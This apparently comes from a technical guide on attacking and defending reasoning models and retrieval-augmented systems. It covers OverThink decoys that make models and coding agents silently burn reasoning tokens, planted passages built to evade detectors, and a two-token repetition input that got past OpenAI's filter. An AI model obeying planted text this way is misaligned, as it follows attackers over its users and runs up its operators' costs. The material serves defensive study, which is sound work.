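### OverThink: planted problems that lengthen the reasoning

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that combines poisoning with exhaustion. The attacker plants a decoy problem, such as a long calculation, in a web page, document or code repository that an application will give to a reasoning model. The model works through the decoy and then answers the user's real question, usually correctly. The user sees a normal answer, and the application's owner pays for the extra reasoning.

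R(q, z) is the number of reasoning tokens the model generates for question q with retrieved text z. In OverThink, the attacker looks for an altered text z* that maximises the expected value of R(q, z*) while keeping the answer close to the original, so operators who look only for wrong answers would miss the attack. PoisonedRAG's attacker, by contrast, needs the answer to change.

The decoy problems that use the most reasoning tokens aren't the ones people find hardest. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku and 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that tasks with many small, checkable steps encourage a model to verify its work, go back and try again. Their decoys were mostly Markov decision processes, which are mathematical problems about choosing a series of actions to earn rewards.

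A language model writes variations of the decoy, and the attacker keeps those that lead to the most reasoning in the target model. The planted text also has to give the target model a plausible reason to solve the decoy without mentioning it in the answer. If the reason is unconvincing, the target model may ignore the decoy or treat it as suspicious.

The main test added the same decoy to the text supplied with every question. FreshQA questions came with Wikipedia text of about 7,000 tokens, while SQuAD questions came with a short paragraph. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens for five of the nine models.

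| Model | FreshQA, before and after | SQuAD, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 160 → 7,440 (46×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 160 → 6,120 (39×) |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 150 → 2,940 (20×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 140 → 2,870 (20×) |
| Mistral | 1,050 → 3,600 (3×) | 260 → 3,490 (13×) |

The 46-fold increase is large because SQuAD questions normally need very little reasoning, while the attack made o1 generate about the same number of tokens on both datasets. The owner's bill grows by a smaller factor than the reasoning does because it also covers input. With o1's token counts and Astra's current prices, the cost of a FreshQA answer would rise from about 8 cents to 35 cents, roughly a factor of four, and that of a SQuAD answer from just under 1 cent to 30 cents, a factor of 34.

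Kumar and colleagues call this a slowdown attack, but they measured tokens rather than time. Delay grows with output length, so answers would probably take several times as long. They also placed the decoys directly in the text the model received, so the results don't account for the chance that a retriever would skip the altered page.

The attack changed accuracy little on the two factual datasets. Accuracy rose from 91% to 95% for o1 on FreshQA and fell from 84% to 80% for GPT-5. But the attack lowered Claude 3.7's accuracy from 80% to 66% on murder mysteries, which require the model to connect clues from a story.

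Attackers can make a model use more reasoning tokens by tailoring the decoy to a page's subject. On FreshQA, the most effective of these decoys raised GPT-5's reasoning to 15,500 tokens. Attackers also don't need access to the target model, since decoys optimised on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by a factor of 12, slightly more than decoys optimised on DeepSeek-R1 itself.

Coding agents were also vulnerable, particularly to decoys in skill files, which give an agent instructions for a type of task. In OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, a poisoned skill file raised reasoning from 722 to 9,175 tokens. In Claude Code, reasoning rose only from 225 to 622 tokens, but other output grew from 2,495 to 10,545. Some agents wrote extra scripts to solve the decoy, which a user might notice. The finished programs still passed all their tests.

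Newer models did not resist better. Under attack, Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

### Which defenses worked against OverThink?

Kumar and colleagues tested three commercial and open-source filters for unsafe or injected prompts, and none flagged the decoys. A math problem contains no forbidden content and doesn't resemble a typical jailbreak.

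They also had a language model clean the retrieved text before the reasoning model read it, either by keeping only the relevant parts or by paraphrasing everything. The table shows results on MuSR, the dataset that includes the murder mysteries. Without an attack, the model used 540 reasoning tokens and answered 60% of questions correctly.

| Defense | General decoy: tokens / accuracy | Decoy written for the page: tokens / accuracy |
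|---|---|---|
| Keep only relevant text | 3,030 / 0% | 450 / 30% |
| Paraphrase | 250 / 50% | 820 / 40% |

With no defense, the general decoy raised reasoning to 3,710 tokens. The relevance filter barely reduced this and led to answers that dealt only with the decoy, probably because it had kept the decoy and removed the story. The filter did remove the decoy written for the page, but apparently removed useful evidence too.

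Paraphrasing worked much better than the researchers' description of the defenses as "largely ineffective" suggests. It eliminated the overhead from the general decoy and most of the overhead from the other. Its effect on accuracy is less certain because the percentages are probably too noisy to rely on. Accuracy was 100% under attack with no defense, compared with 60% without an attack. Paraphrasing every passage also uses tokens and takes time, even when nobody is attacking.

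Lowering the effort setting reduced the number of extra reasoning tokens but did not prevent the attack. At low effort, o1's reasoning rose from 350 to 4,940 tokens, while at high effort it rose from 810 to 10,180. Kumar and colleagues suggest choosing the effort from the user's question alone, so that planted text can't make the system select a higher setting. They also propose monitoring the reasoning for unrelated problems, but they did not test this.

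The decoy in the main test added only about 330 tokens to the input for most models, so a length check would not have caught it. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* concludes that systems should enforce budgets by design instead of trying to recognise every attack. A cap on reasoning limits the computation, but the model may reach it before it has written an answer. The user then gets an incomplete or empty response, so the attack still disrupts the service.

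### Setting a token budget

A character limit is a poor substitute for a token limit, as the 16-character examples show. Breitenbach and Wood found that, with the tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, "accomplishment" is one token with a space before it and three without. An application should therefore count tokens with its model's tokenizer, after adding the instructions and retrieved passages. It can apply a rough file-size limit first, so that a huge upload doesn't overload the tokenizer.

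A single overall limit still lets a long document crowd out everything else in the request. Separate budgets for each part of the request prevent this. The following table shows example budgets for an application that allows 20,000 tokens per request.

| Part of the request | Tokens | What to do if it doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | 1,000 | Correct the instructions before release |
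| User's message | 2,000 | Return an error that states the limit |
| Earlier conversation | 3,000 | Remove or summarise old messages and record the change |
| Retrieved passages | 8,000 | Leave out whole passages and record which ones |
| Reasoning and answer | 6,000 | Stop and tell the user that the answer is incomplete |

No document or message can displace the developer's instructions, because 1,000 tokens are reserved for them. At Astra's prices, the most expensive request would cost 35 cents, compared with $22.43 without these limits. But an average OverThink attack on o1 would use up the 6,000 tokens allotted to reasoning and the answer, so a developer must weigh the cost of a higher cap against the risk of empty answers.

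Rejecting an oversized message is safer than silently shortening it, because the user then knows that the model hasn't read all of it. If a retrieved passage is too long, the application should omit it and continue with the request. Otherwise, an attacker could prevent a question from being answered by planting a very long document. However the application handles long text, a safety filter must examine everything the model will read.

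### Limiting time and spending

Limits on the number of requests don't control cost well. In the example above, 60 ordinary questions an hour cost the application's owner $3.60, but if each one triggers the longest possible output, they cost $307. *ThinkTrap* notes that input limits, rate limits and token quotas still allow a slow, steady series of expensive queries. Quotas should therefore count tokens or money over a day or a month as well as requests per minute.

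The provider's own limits won't necessarily protect a customer's budget. An account on the lowest tier OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra can use a million tokens a minute. At that model's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the account could spend roughly $600 to $3,000 an hour. OpenAI automatically raises the limit as a customer spends more, so an unnoticed attack could help raise it.

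Agents need a limit for the whole task, since each step may be a separate request. Fifty steps at 35 cents each cost $17.50. OWASP's *LLM04*, an earlier version of its entry on exhaustion, describes a web page that causes a tool to make many more web requests while answering a harmless question. It recommends limiting both the number of queued actions and the total number of actions. It also mentions an attacker who used a leaked administrator token to change rate limits at the software company Sourcegraph. Ordinary users and agents should not be able to change these limits.

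### Repetition detectors and OpenAI's filter

A repetition detector looks for text that contains little variety for its length. One simple measure uses sequences of n neighbouring tokens:

repetition = 1 − (distinct sequences / total sequences)

The score is near 0 for varied text and near 1 for repetitive text. Another method is to compress the text with a program such as gzip. English prose usually shrinks to somewhat under half its size, while thousands of copies of one phrase shrink to around 1% or less.

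OpenAI's first filter for repeated tokens was too narrow. OpenAI added it in response to the training-data attack by Nasr, Carlini and others, but it blocked only repeated single tokens. On January 8, 2024, Breitenbach and Wood got past it with 2,048 copies of a two-token phrase. They reported this on January 24 and found five days later that OpenAI had started blocking the phrase.

The two tokens alternate, so a filter that looks only for the same token twice in a row would miss this input. But the text contains 4,095 pairs of neighbouring tokens, only two of them distinct, so its repetition score for n = 2 is 0.9995. A detector that measures general repetitiveness would have caught both versions, whereas OpenAI's original filter apparently caught only the published one.

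Repetition detectors can't replace length limits, because a long novel isn't repetitive. They would also miss an eight-token request to repeat a phrase forever, but software could check the output and stop the model once it starts looping.

### Code, logs and tables

Many legitimate inputs are long and repetitive. A server log may contain thousands of lines that differ only in their timestamps, a spreadsheet may consist mostly of zeros, and code repeats the same structures. A threshold strict enough to catch every attack would probably block some of these inputs. Breitenbach and Wood don't report how often OpenAI's filter blocked harmless text.

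When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches every attack but also flags 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests, it would correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag 9,999, so about 99% of its alerts would be false. Automatically blocking flagged requests would then mostly block ordinary users.

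Different thresholds for different sources would reduce this problem. Customers have little reason to send a customer-service chatbot 2,000 copies of a phrase, but a coding assistant may receive repetitive logs every day. For a log, the application could apply a smaller budget or ask the user which period matters. It could also replace identical lines with one copy and a count, but this may remove the order and timing that the user needs to find a fault.

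## Can planted documents be detected?

Detectors can find many planted documents, especially those that resemble the attacks they were designed to catch. In tests, several methods removed nearly all PoisonedRAG passages. They did worse when attackers mixed different kinds of passage or wrote passages to evade the detector, and some of them can't catch a single planted passage. Most of these detectors can also flag honest passages, because the signals they use, such as close agreement between passages or a strong effect on the answer, are also signs of good evidence.

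### Checks before indexing

A false document can read exactly like a true one, so its origin is often a better signal than its wording. An operator can keep a record of each document's address, author, last modification time and approver. The record can include a hash, a short code computed from the content, so that staff can check whether the file has changed since its approval. When the software splits a document into passages, it should copy the record to each one so that staff can easily find every passage that came from a bad file.

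Write permissions limit who can plant a document. For example, a company might let all its staff use a shared drive but index only folders that have a named owner. It can't stop customers from sending e-mails and support tickets, but it can keep those in a separate index and use each customer's messages only for questions about that customer. For sources that change often, a reviewer can look at only the changes. A delay before indexing gives wiki editors time to undo a malicious change, though it makes the system's answers less current.

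Scanners can look for text that a person wouldn't see, such as white letters on a white background or invisible Unicode characters. One method is to render the page as an image, read it with optical character recognition, and compare the result with the text extracted from the file. Other scanners look for instructions addressed to a language model. The one tested against CorruptRAG caught most direct instructions but few false claims. At its false-alarm rate of 20%, it would flag more than half a million legitimate passages in the Natural Questions knowledge base.

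An attacker can avoid these scans by stating the false claim openly. Getting past the source checks is harder and may require an insider, a stolen account or a trusted site where strangers can post. Most poisoning experiments put the planted passages directly into the knowledge base, so it's difficult to say how much protection source checks give.

### Perplexity and embedding length

For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, perplexity, the measure of how unlikely the text is, equals

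PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Attackers who swap tokens to raise a similarity score tend to produce improbable strings, so their passages should have high perplexity.

The length of a passage's embedding is another possible signal, since some optimised passages rank highly because their vectors are long. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, tested both signals against nine attacks. For each signal, they set the threshold at the highest value among 1,000 random legitimate texts and flagged any passage above it. The table shows the share of planted passages that each test missed, with E5 as the retriever.

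| Attack | Perplexity, Natural Questions | Perplexity, HotpotQA | Length, Natural Questions | Length, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box PoisonedRAG | 100% | 100% | 60% | 90% |
| White-box PoisonedRAG | 100% | 74% | 58% | 81% |
| Planted instruction | 100% | 100% | 37% | 97% |
| Jamming | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Phantom | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| AgentPoison | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

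The perplexity test caught every Phantom and AgentPoison passage on HotpotQA but none on Natural Questions. This is probably because of the threshold, which a single strange text among the 1,000 benign ones, such as a badly formatted table, can raise above the perplexity of almost anything an attacker would write.

A lower threshold helps only somewhat. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a perplexity threshold that 10% of ordinary texts exceed. On HotpotQA, it missed 46% of black-box PoisonedRAG passages and wrongly flagged 18% of clean ones. On Natural Questions, it still missed every planted passage. An attacker can evade a perplexity test by having a language model write the passage.

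The length test did no better with Contriever as the retriever, missing between 78% and 100% of planted passages, depending on the attack. Li and colleagues had found optimised passages with vectors five times the normal length on the same retriever, but the system in this test ranked passages by cosine similarity, which gives an attacker no reason to lengthen a vector.

The length test also shows that setting a threshold on random texts can mislead. The threshold was set so that none of the 1,000 random texts exceeded it, yet with E5 the test flagged 9% to 28% of the honest passages near the Natural Questions target questions. The passages a retriever selects for a question aren't a random sample of the knowledge base, so an operator should set thresholds using passages that the system retrieves.

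### Hiding or splitting parts of a passage

RAGPart and RAGMask, which Pathmanathan and colleagues proposed in 2025, examine which parts of a passage are responsible for its rank. RAGMask hides some tokens and measures how far the passage's similarity to the question falls. RAGPart divides documents into parts and uses their embeddings, which limits how much one stretch of optimised text can raise a document's rank.

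The earlier worked example with two-number embeddings shows why this could work. The planted passage had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the question. Removing the copied question leaves only the false text and lowers the similarity to 0.60, well below the honest passage's 0.96. An honest passage usually spreads its relevant words more evenly, so hiding a few of them should matter less.

An attacker could avoid such a sharp drop by making the whole passage relevant, which isn't hard for some questions. On HotpotQA, Zou and colleagues' false texts ranked highly even without a copied question, so RAGMask would have had no pasted question to detect. A short, legitimate passage may also depend heavily on one product name or date, and hiding that term could make the passage look suspicious.

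### FilterRAG: shared words

FilterRAG examines the passages after retrieval. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start from the idea that a PoisonedRAG passage has to match the question and support an answer in very few words. A small language model first answers the question from each passage separately. The filter then counts how often words similar to those in the question or that answer appear in the passage, and divides by the number of different words in the passage:

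density = occurrences of matching words / number of different words

Suppose matching words occur 12 times in a planted passage with 40 different words. Its density is 12/40, or 0.30, which is above the default threshold of 0.2, so the filter removes it. A legitimate passage with 12 matching occurrences and 100 different words has a density of 0.12, so the filter keeps it.

With GPT-4 as the generator, FilterRAG cut the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 90% to 9% on HotpotQA, from 82% to 9% on MS-MARCO and from 87% to 3% on Natural Questions. Accuracy was one to four percentage points lower than in a system with no planted passages. However, the test favoured the filter, which always received two planted and two genuine passages and had to keep two, so there was always enough genuine evidence to select.

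The threshold also needs careful tuning. On MS-MARCO, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 84% to 62% because the filter removed too many legitimate passages. Raising it to 0.3 let the attack succeed 20% of the time. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the threshold with a classifier that also uses perplexity and the probability of the small model's answer. It was slightly more accurate in most of the black-box tests, but training it requires labelled examples of planted passages.

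The filter compares meanings instead of exact words because attackers might use synonyms. When Edemacu and colleagues required exact matches, the planted share of the passages that reached GPT-4 rose from 6.5% to 41.5%. Judging by the formula, attackers could evade the filter more simply by adding unrelated detail, so that the passage has more different words. Zou and colleagues found that the length of the false text made little difference to their attack, so this padding may not weaken the attack much. The formula also penalizes short, direct FAQ entries, which could easily have a density above 0.2.

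### TrustRAG and GuardRAG: passages that are too alike

An attacker who plants five passages for one question usually writes five versions of the same false claim, which may be more alike than honest passages on the subject are. TrustRAG therefore groups the retrieved passages by their embeddings and looks for a group whose members are very similar. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that TrustRAG also checks how much wording the members share, using ROUGE-L, a measure based on long sequences of words in the same order. This helps it avoid removing an honest passage in the same group. It then compares the remaining text with the model's internal knowledge.

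Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, tested the assumption directly with three attacks and three datasets. In 896 of 900 cases, the planted passages were closer to each other than to the honest ones. Their method, published in October 2026, has three stages:

1. It retrieves ten passages instead of five and removes near-duplicates, keeping the higher-ranked copy.
2. It measures the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and finds the largest gap between two of them. The midpoint of the gap becomes the threshold for grouping passages into clusters.
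3. It scores every cluster of at least three passages and removes the one with the highest score. If there is no such cluster, it removes nothing.

For example, if the sorted distances are 0.30, 0.30, 0.34, 0.62, 0.62 and 0.70, the largest gap is between 0.34 and 0.62, so the threshold is 0.48. The three closest passages then form a cluster, and the others stay separate. The threshold varies by question because passages on some subjects are naturally more alike than passages on others. If the threshold exceeds 0.702, a limit based on ordinary retrieval results, GuardRAG doesn't group the passages at all.

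The score multiplies three quantities:

suspicion = relevance to the question × log(size + 1) × 1 / (average distance from the centre)

A cluster of five passages with a relevance of 0.9 and an average distance of 0.2 scores 0.9 × 1.79 × 5 = 8.1. A looser cluster of three, with a relevance of 0.8 and an average distance of 0.4, scores 0.8 × 1.39 × 2.5 = 2.8, so GuardRAG would remove the first cluster.

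With GuardRAG in place, attacks using five black-box PoisonedRAG passages had an average success rate across six generators of 4.0% on HotpotQA, 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8.0% on MS-MARCO. White-box passages succeeded more often, at 6.0%, 5.7% and 16.2% respectively. GuardRAG makes no extra calls to a language model, so it adds little computation. Most of the benefit came from removing clusters of passages, since retrieving ten passages without any filtering lowered the attack success rate only from 76% to 74% in a test with three planted passages.

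Jiao and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. They first split the five planted passages into two groups with different content, but GuardRAG still removed 99% of the passages. It removes only one cluster per question, so the two groups must nearly always have ended up in the same cluster and can't have been very different. In a stronger test, the attacker wrote 15 candidate passages and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose five that were harder to group. GuardRAG then removed 72% of them, and the attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without the defense.

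The easiest way to evade GuardRAG is to plant only one or two passages, because it never removes a cluster of fewer than three. CorruptRAG and AuthChain need only one. GuardRAG can also remove honest passages because they agree with each other. When the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean knowledge base, it removed 36% of the honest passages and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. It could also remove news reports of the same event for this reason.

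### ShieldRAG: searching again for each possible answer

An attacker can combine planted passages made by different methods, so that they support the same false answer without being similar enough to form an obvious group. Wei and colleagues built ShieldRAG, published in November 2026, for such attacks.

ShieldRAG first removes passages that share unusually few or unusually many words with the question. The upper limit is meant to catch passages that contain a pasted copy of the question. A language model then writes a candidate answer from each remaining passage separately, and the system runs a new search for each candidate. The new searches exclude the passages that supplied the candidates, so a planted passage can't serve as evidence for its own claim. The model removes unsupported claims from the new evidence, writes down relevant information from its training, and uses both to answer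 the question.

In the mixed attack, the researchers chose the method for each planted passage at random from PoisonedRAG, AuthChain and SentAttack, which optimises sentences to raise a document's rank. The table shows results with five planted passages per question and Llama 3.1 8B as the generator. The last column gives the model's accuracy when it answered without any documents.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, TrustRAG | Attack success, ShieldRAG | Accuracy, ShieldRAG | Accuracy, no documents |
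|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 88% | 21% | 14% | 57% | 56% |
| Natural Questions | 64% | 13% | 5% | 77% | 81% |
| MS-MARCO | 66% | 14% | 10% | 80% | 82% |

Mixing the methods made clustering less effective. Against PoisonedRAG alone, TrustRAG had held the attack's success rate to 2–7% on these datasets. ShieldRAG did better against the mixture, but its answers there were no more accurate overall than if the model had ignored the documents. When asked how many seasons a television series had, for example, ShieldRAG found no answer in the new evidence and got the right one from the model's memory. Relying on memory wouldn't work for questions about a company's private information.

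The second search still returned at least one planted passage for 58% of Natural Questions targets. One likely reason is that ShieldRAG excludes only the passages that supplied a candidate answer, so a passage that the word filter rejected in the first round can come back if it matches a new query.

An attacker who knows the filter's limits can write passages that fall between them. In a test on HotpotQA, GPT-4o rewrote planted passages using their filter scores as feedback. After up to ten rewrites per question, the average number of planted passages that passed the first filter rose from 1.1 to 2.3, and the attack's success rate rose from 20% to 27%. The small increase in success rate suggests that ShieldRAG doesn't depend on the word filter alone. However, ShieldRAG makes nine calls to the language model per question and takes almost five times as long as an ordinary RAG system.

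### RAGuard: removing one passage at a time

RAGuard, from July 2026, looks for a passage that has an unusually strong effect on the answer. (An unrelated method from 2025 has the same name.) Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, first train the retriever to rank altered passages lower. The system then answers the question with all k retrieved passages, and again k times with a different passage missing each time. It gives passage i the score

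Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + λ · max(0, ΔHᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without passage i. ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when that passage is missing, and λ is 0.5. The system removes the passage with the highest score.

Suppose one of five passages names Tim Cook as OpenAI's chief executive and the model repeats it. Removing that passage changes the answer to Sam Altman. If the similarity between the two answers is 0.4 and the uncertainty falls from 1.2 to 0.8, the planted passage scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Removing one of the genuine passages hardly changes the answer, so they score close to zero.

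RAGuard reports no successful attacks in any defended configuration on Natural Questions. But even without the filter, attacks succeeded on only 2.9% to 10.1% of questions with the dense retrievers. Each condition had between 33 and 190 questions that an attack could affect, and with no successes in 33 questions, the true success rate could still be as high as about 9%. The researchers ran each condition once and did not test PoisonedRAG. The defense needs k + 1 model runs, or six when k is 5, though a locally run model can process the last five as one batch.

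PoisonedRAG would be a much harder test, because its passages support one another. If two planted passages make the same claim, removing either one leaves the other in place, so the answer stays the same. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose repeating the procedure after each removal, but they have not measured how well that works.

RAGuard works best against a single planted passage and GuardRAG against three or more, so two agreeing passages could get past both. RAGuard may also discard the best evidence available when only one honest passage contains the answer, because removing that passage changes the answer a great deal. Many questions about a company's own documents probably have only one such passage.

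### Signals inside the model

RevPRAG detects poisoned answers from the generator's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. Tan and colleagues, who developed it, found that activations show different patterns when a model gives a correct answer and when it gives a poisoned one. The attacker can make a passage fluent and relevant but has less direct control over the activations it causes. Edemacu and colleagues point out that the operator needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. An attacker with a copy of the same open model could in principle search for passages that produce normal-looking activations.

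Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, developed a related method called TRACE. It runs before the model writes an answer, so nobody has to report an error first. For each token in a retrieved passage, it computes

influence(xᵢ) = ‖ ∇ log P(y | x) ‖

where the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the token's embedding xᵢ, and y is a fixed phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". A large value means that a small change to the token would greatly change the probability of that phrase.

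TRACE collects the most influential words in each passage, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same word or phrase appears in enough passages, TRACE repeats the calculation with it in place of y, and raises an alarm if influential words also recur in this second round. Several planted passages that support the same false answer should produce this pattern, and the recurring words often reveal that answer. On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, TRACE identified part of the attacker's target answer about 90% of the time.

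At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected more than 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks with nearly all the models tested. Its false-alarm rate of below 10% came from a different setting. At a balanced setting, it caught 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean questions. The false-alarm rate was 39% in a small test where at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer.

TRACE's balanced setting requires a phrase to recur in at least four of the five passages, so an attacker who plants three or fewer would usually evade detection. TRACE also needs gradients, which providers of closed models don't offer, and it flags the whole set of passages without identifying which ones to remove.

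### Tracing a wrong answer back to its source

If a planted passage gets past every filter, a user may still notice the wrong answer and report it. The operator then has the question and the false answer, which is much more information than a filter has in advance. RAGForensics, the tracing system that Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, uses both. It retrieves the top k passages for the question and asks a language model whether each one leads towards the reported answer. It sets aside the passages that do and searches again until it has k passages that the model classifies as harmless.

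After deleting planted passages, an operator must search again because the attacker may have planted more than the system retrieves at once. If the top five results are all planted and the operator deletes only those, planted passages ranked sixth to tenth can move up and produce the same false answer.

In tests against PoisonedRAG and planted instructions, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of legitimate ones. When attackers added a sentence claiming that the passage led to the correct answer, or included the correct answer in the text, RAGForensics missed at most 4.7% of planted passages.

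It did much worse against attacks that make a system refuse to answer. The table shows how often five attacks succeeded on Natural Questions after the operator removed the passages that each tracing method identified. RAGOrigin is the method from *Who Taught the Lie?*.

| Attack | Before removal | After RAGForensics | After RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box PoisonedRAG | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Jamming | 85% | 68% | 0% |
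| BadRAG | 97% | 78% | 0% |
| Phantom | 99% | 90% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | 93% | 93% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to instructions in the planted passages, which mislead the language model that RAGForensics uses as a judge. RAGOrigin calculates scores instead of using a model as a judge. It ranks the passages in the knowledge base by similarity to the question, then has the generator answer from each successive group of k passages. It stops once half the groups tested don't produce the wrong answer. For example, if the first five passages produce the wrong answer and the next five don't, RAGOrigin examines those ten.

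RAGOrigin gives each of these passages three scores: its similarity to the question, how well it helps a language model predict the words of the question, and how probable it makes the wrong answer. It puts the scores on a common scale, averages them and divides the passages into two clusters. It treats the cluster with the higher average as planted. Across five datasets and nine attacks, it missed at most about 1% of planted passages and wrongly flagged no more than 3% of legitimate ones. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors.

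To evade RAGOrigin, an attacker would need a passage that is hard to link to both the question and the false answer, but such a passage would also be less likely to work. Tracing is therefore harder to evade than a filter based on writing style. However, tracing can begin only after someone recognises that the answer is wrong, and people often consult a RAG system because they don't know the answer.

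The wrong answer may also have nothing to do with planted text. RAGOrigin always divides the passages into two clusters, so it could flag legitimate passages for a mistake the model made on its own. With RAGForensics, the operator can check for this by asking the question again without the suspected passages. If the same wrong answer comes back, poisoning probably wasn't the cause.

False reports are another risk. RAGForensics tells its judge to ignore whether the reported answer is correct, so someone who reports a true answer as false could get the judge to flag the legitimate passages that support it. Both methods' main tests assume that users report honestly. Operators should have a person review flagged passages before deleting them, especially if anyone on the internet can submit a report.

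### Removing every copy

Deleting a planted web page or file may not change the system's answers, because the retriever searches the index, not the original files. Unless the deletion also removes the planted passages from the index, the retriever can keep returning them. If an operator removes the passages from the index but leaves the source in place, the next scheduled update may add them again.

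Some applications also cache search results or complete answers, so a user who asks the same question may get the stored false answer without a new search. An agent may have saved the claim in its memory without a link to the source document. People may have copied it into a report or an internal wiki page, which the system later indexes as an independent source. Deleting the planted passage doesn't remove these copies, and the tracing methods search only the knowledge base, so they wouldn't find a claim in a cache or an agent's memory.

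A thorough clean-up starts by blocking the source so that the system can't import it again. The operator should keep a copy outside the index for investigation, then remove every passage with the same source record, along with any other documents from the same account or site that a review finds suspicious. The operator also has to delete cached answers and saved memories that depended on those passages, which is feasible only if the system recorded which passages it used for each answer. The operator can then ask the target question again in several wordings, both in a new conversation and through any agent that might remember the false claim.

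## Can the answer stay correct when planted documents are retrieved?

The answer can stay correct if enough of the passages that reach the generator are genuine and answer the question. Some defenses limit how much any one passage can influence the answer, so they can tolerate planted text that detectors have missed. A few of these have mathematical guarantees. Other defenses compare the passages with what the model learned in training, which helps with facts the training covered but can lead the model to reject true news.

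### RobustRAG: a separate answer from each passage

An ordinary RAG system gives the generator all the retrieved passages at once, so a single planted passage can discredit the others, as in the CorruptRAG attack. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed RobustRAG to prevent this in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers the question from each passage separately, so one planted passage can corrupt only one answer, and the software then combines the answers.

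Simply counting identical answers works badly, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different. RobustRAG has two ways of combining free text. The first uses keywords:

1. The model answers from each passage, or responds "I don't know" if the passage isn't relevant. The software drops the "I don't know" responses.
2. It extracts keywords from the remaining n answers and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within one answer doesn't raise its count.
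3. It keeps the words whose count is at least 0.2n or 3, whichever is lower.
4. The model answers the question again from those words alone, without the passages.

Suppose ten passages about the world's highest mountain produce eight answers that name Everest, one "I don't know", and one answer from a planted passage that names Mount Fuji. Excluding the "I don't know", n = 9 and the threshold is 1.8, so the rule keeps "Everest" and drops "Fuji". The rule is weaker when few passages answer the question. With five answers, the threshold falls to 1, so the rule keeps a word even if it comes from only a single planted passage.

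The second method works one token at a time. The model calculates probabilities for the next token separately for each passage, and the software adds up each token's probabilities across passages. If the leading token is ahead by more than a set margin, the system uses it. Otherwise, it uses the token the model would choose without any documents. A probability can't exceed 1, so a planted passage can add at most 1 to a token's total. If "Everest" has a total of 6.5 from nine honest passages and the runner-up has 1.5, one planted passage can raise the runner-up only to 2.5. This method loses less detail in long answers than the keyword method, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities, whereas the keyword method works with any model.

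### What a certified guarantee covers

A certified guarantee is a proven lower limit on the quality of an answer, which holds for every attack within stated bounds. For a question q with the correct answer a, Xiang and colleagues define it as

M(defense(q, P′), a) ≥ τ for every P′ in A(P, k′)

P is the set of passages the system retrieves without an attack. A(P, k′) contains every set an attacker can produce by adding k′ passages, which push out the same number of original ones. M scores the system's response. For short factual questions, M is 1 if the response contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, so τ = 1 means no such attack can remove the correct answer.

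The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole system, writes anything in the planted passages and gives them any rank. It therefore covers the fluent passages that Yang and colleagues designed to get past rerankers, as long as no more than k′ of them reach the context. It assumes that the attacker can't change the model or the remaining passages, and that the model always gives the same output for the same input.

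Certifying the keyword method involves finding which words an attacker could force the system to keep or drop. The model then answers from every possible combination of those words, and the guarantee is based on the worst result. This requires the correct answer and a clean set of passages, so researchers can do it for test questions, but an operator can't do it for a user's new question.

The table shows results for the keyword method with Llama 2 7B, ten retrieved passages and 100 questions per dataset. RealtimeQA consists of questions about current events.

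| Dataset | Plain RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | Plain RAG, one false passage | RobustRAG, one false passage | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | 61% | 64% | 9% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 33% | 55% | 31% |

The last two columns differ a lot because the certified figure allows for attacks that nobody has tried. Against the worst possible single passage, RobustRAG's accuracy on RealtimeQA would be somewhere between 34% and 64%. Much of the uncertainty comes from combining free-text answers. On a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, where the system could count votes, accuracy was 78% without an attack and the certified figure was 69%.

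RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as plain RAG in a test with Mistral 7B. It makes ten separate calls, but the time increased less than tenfold because each call processes only one passage.

### A voting example

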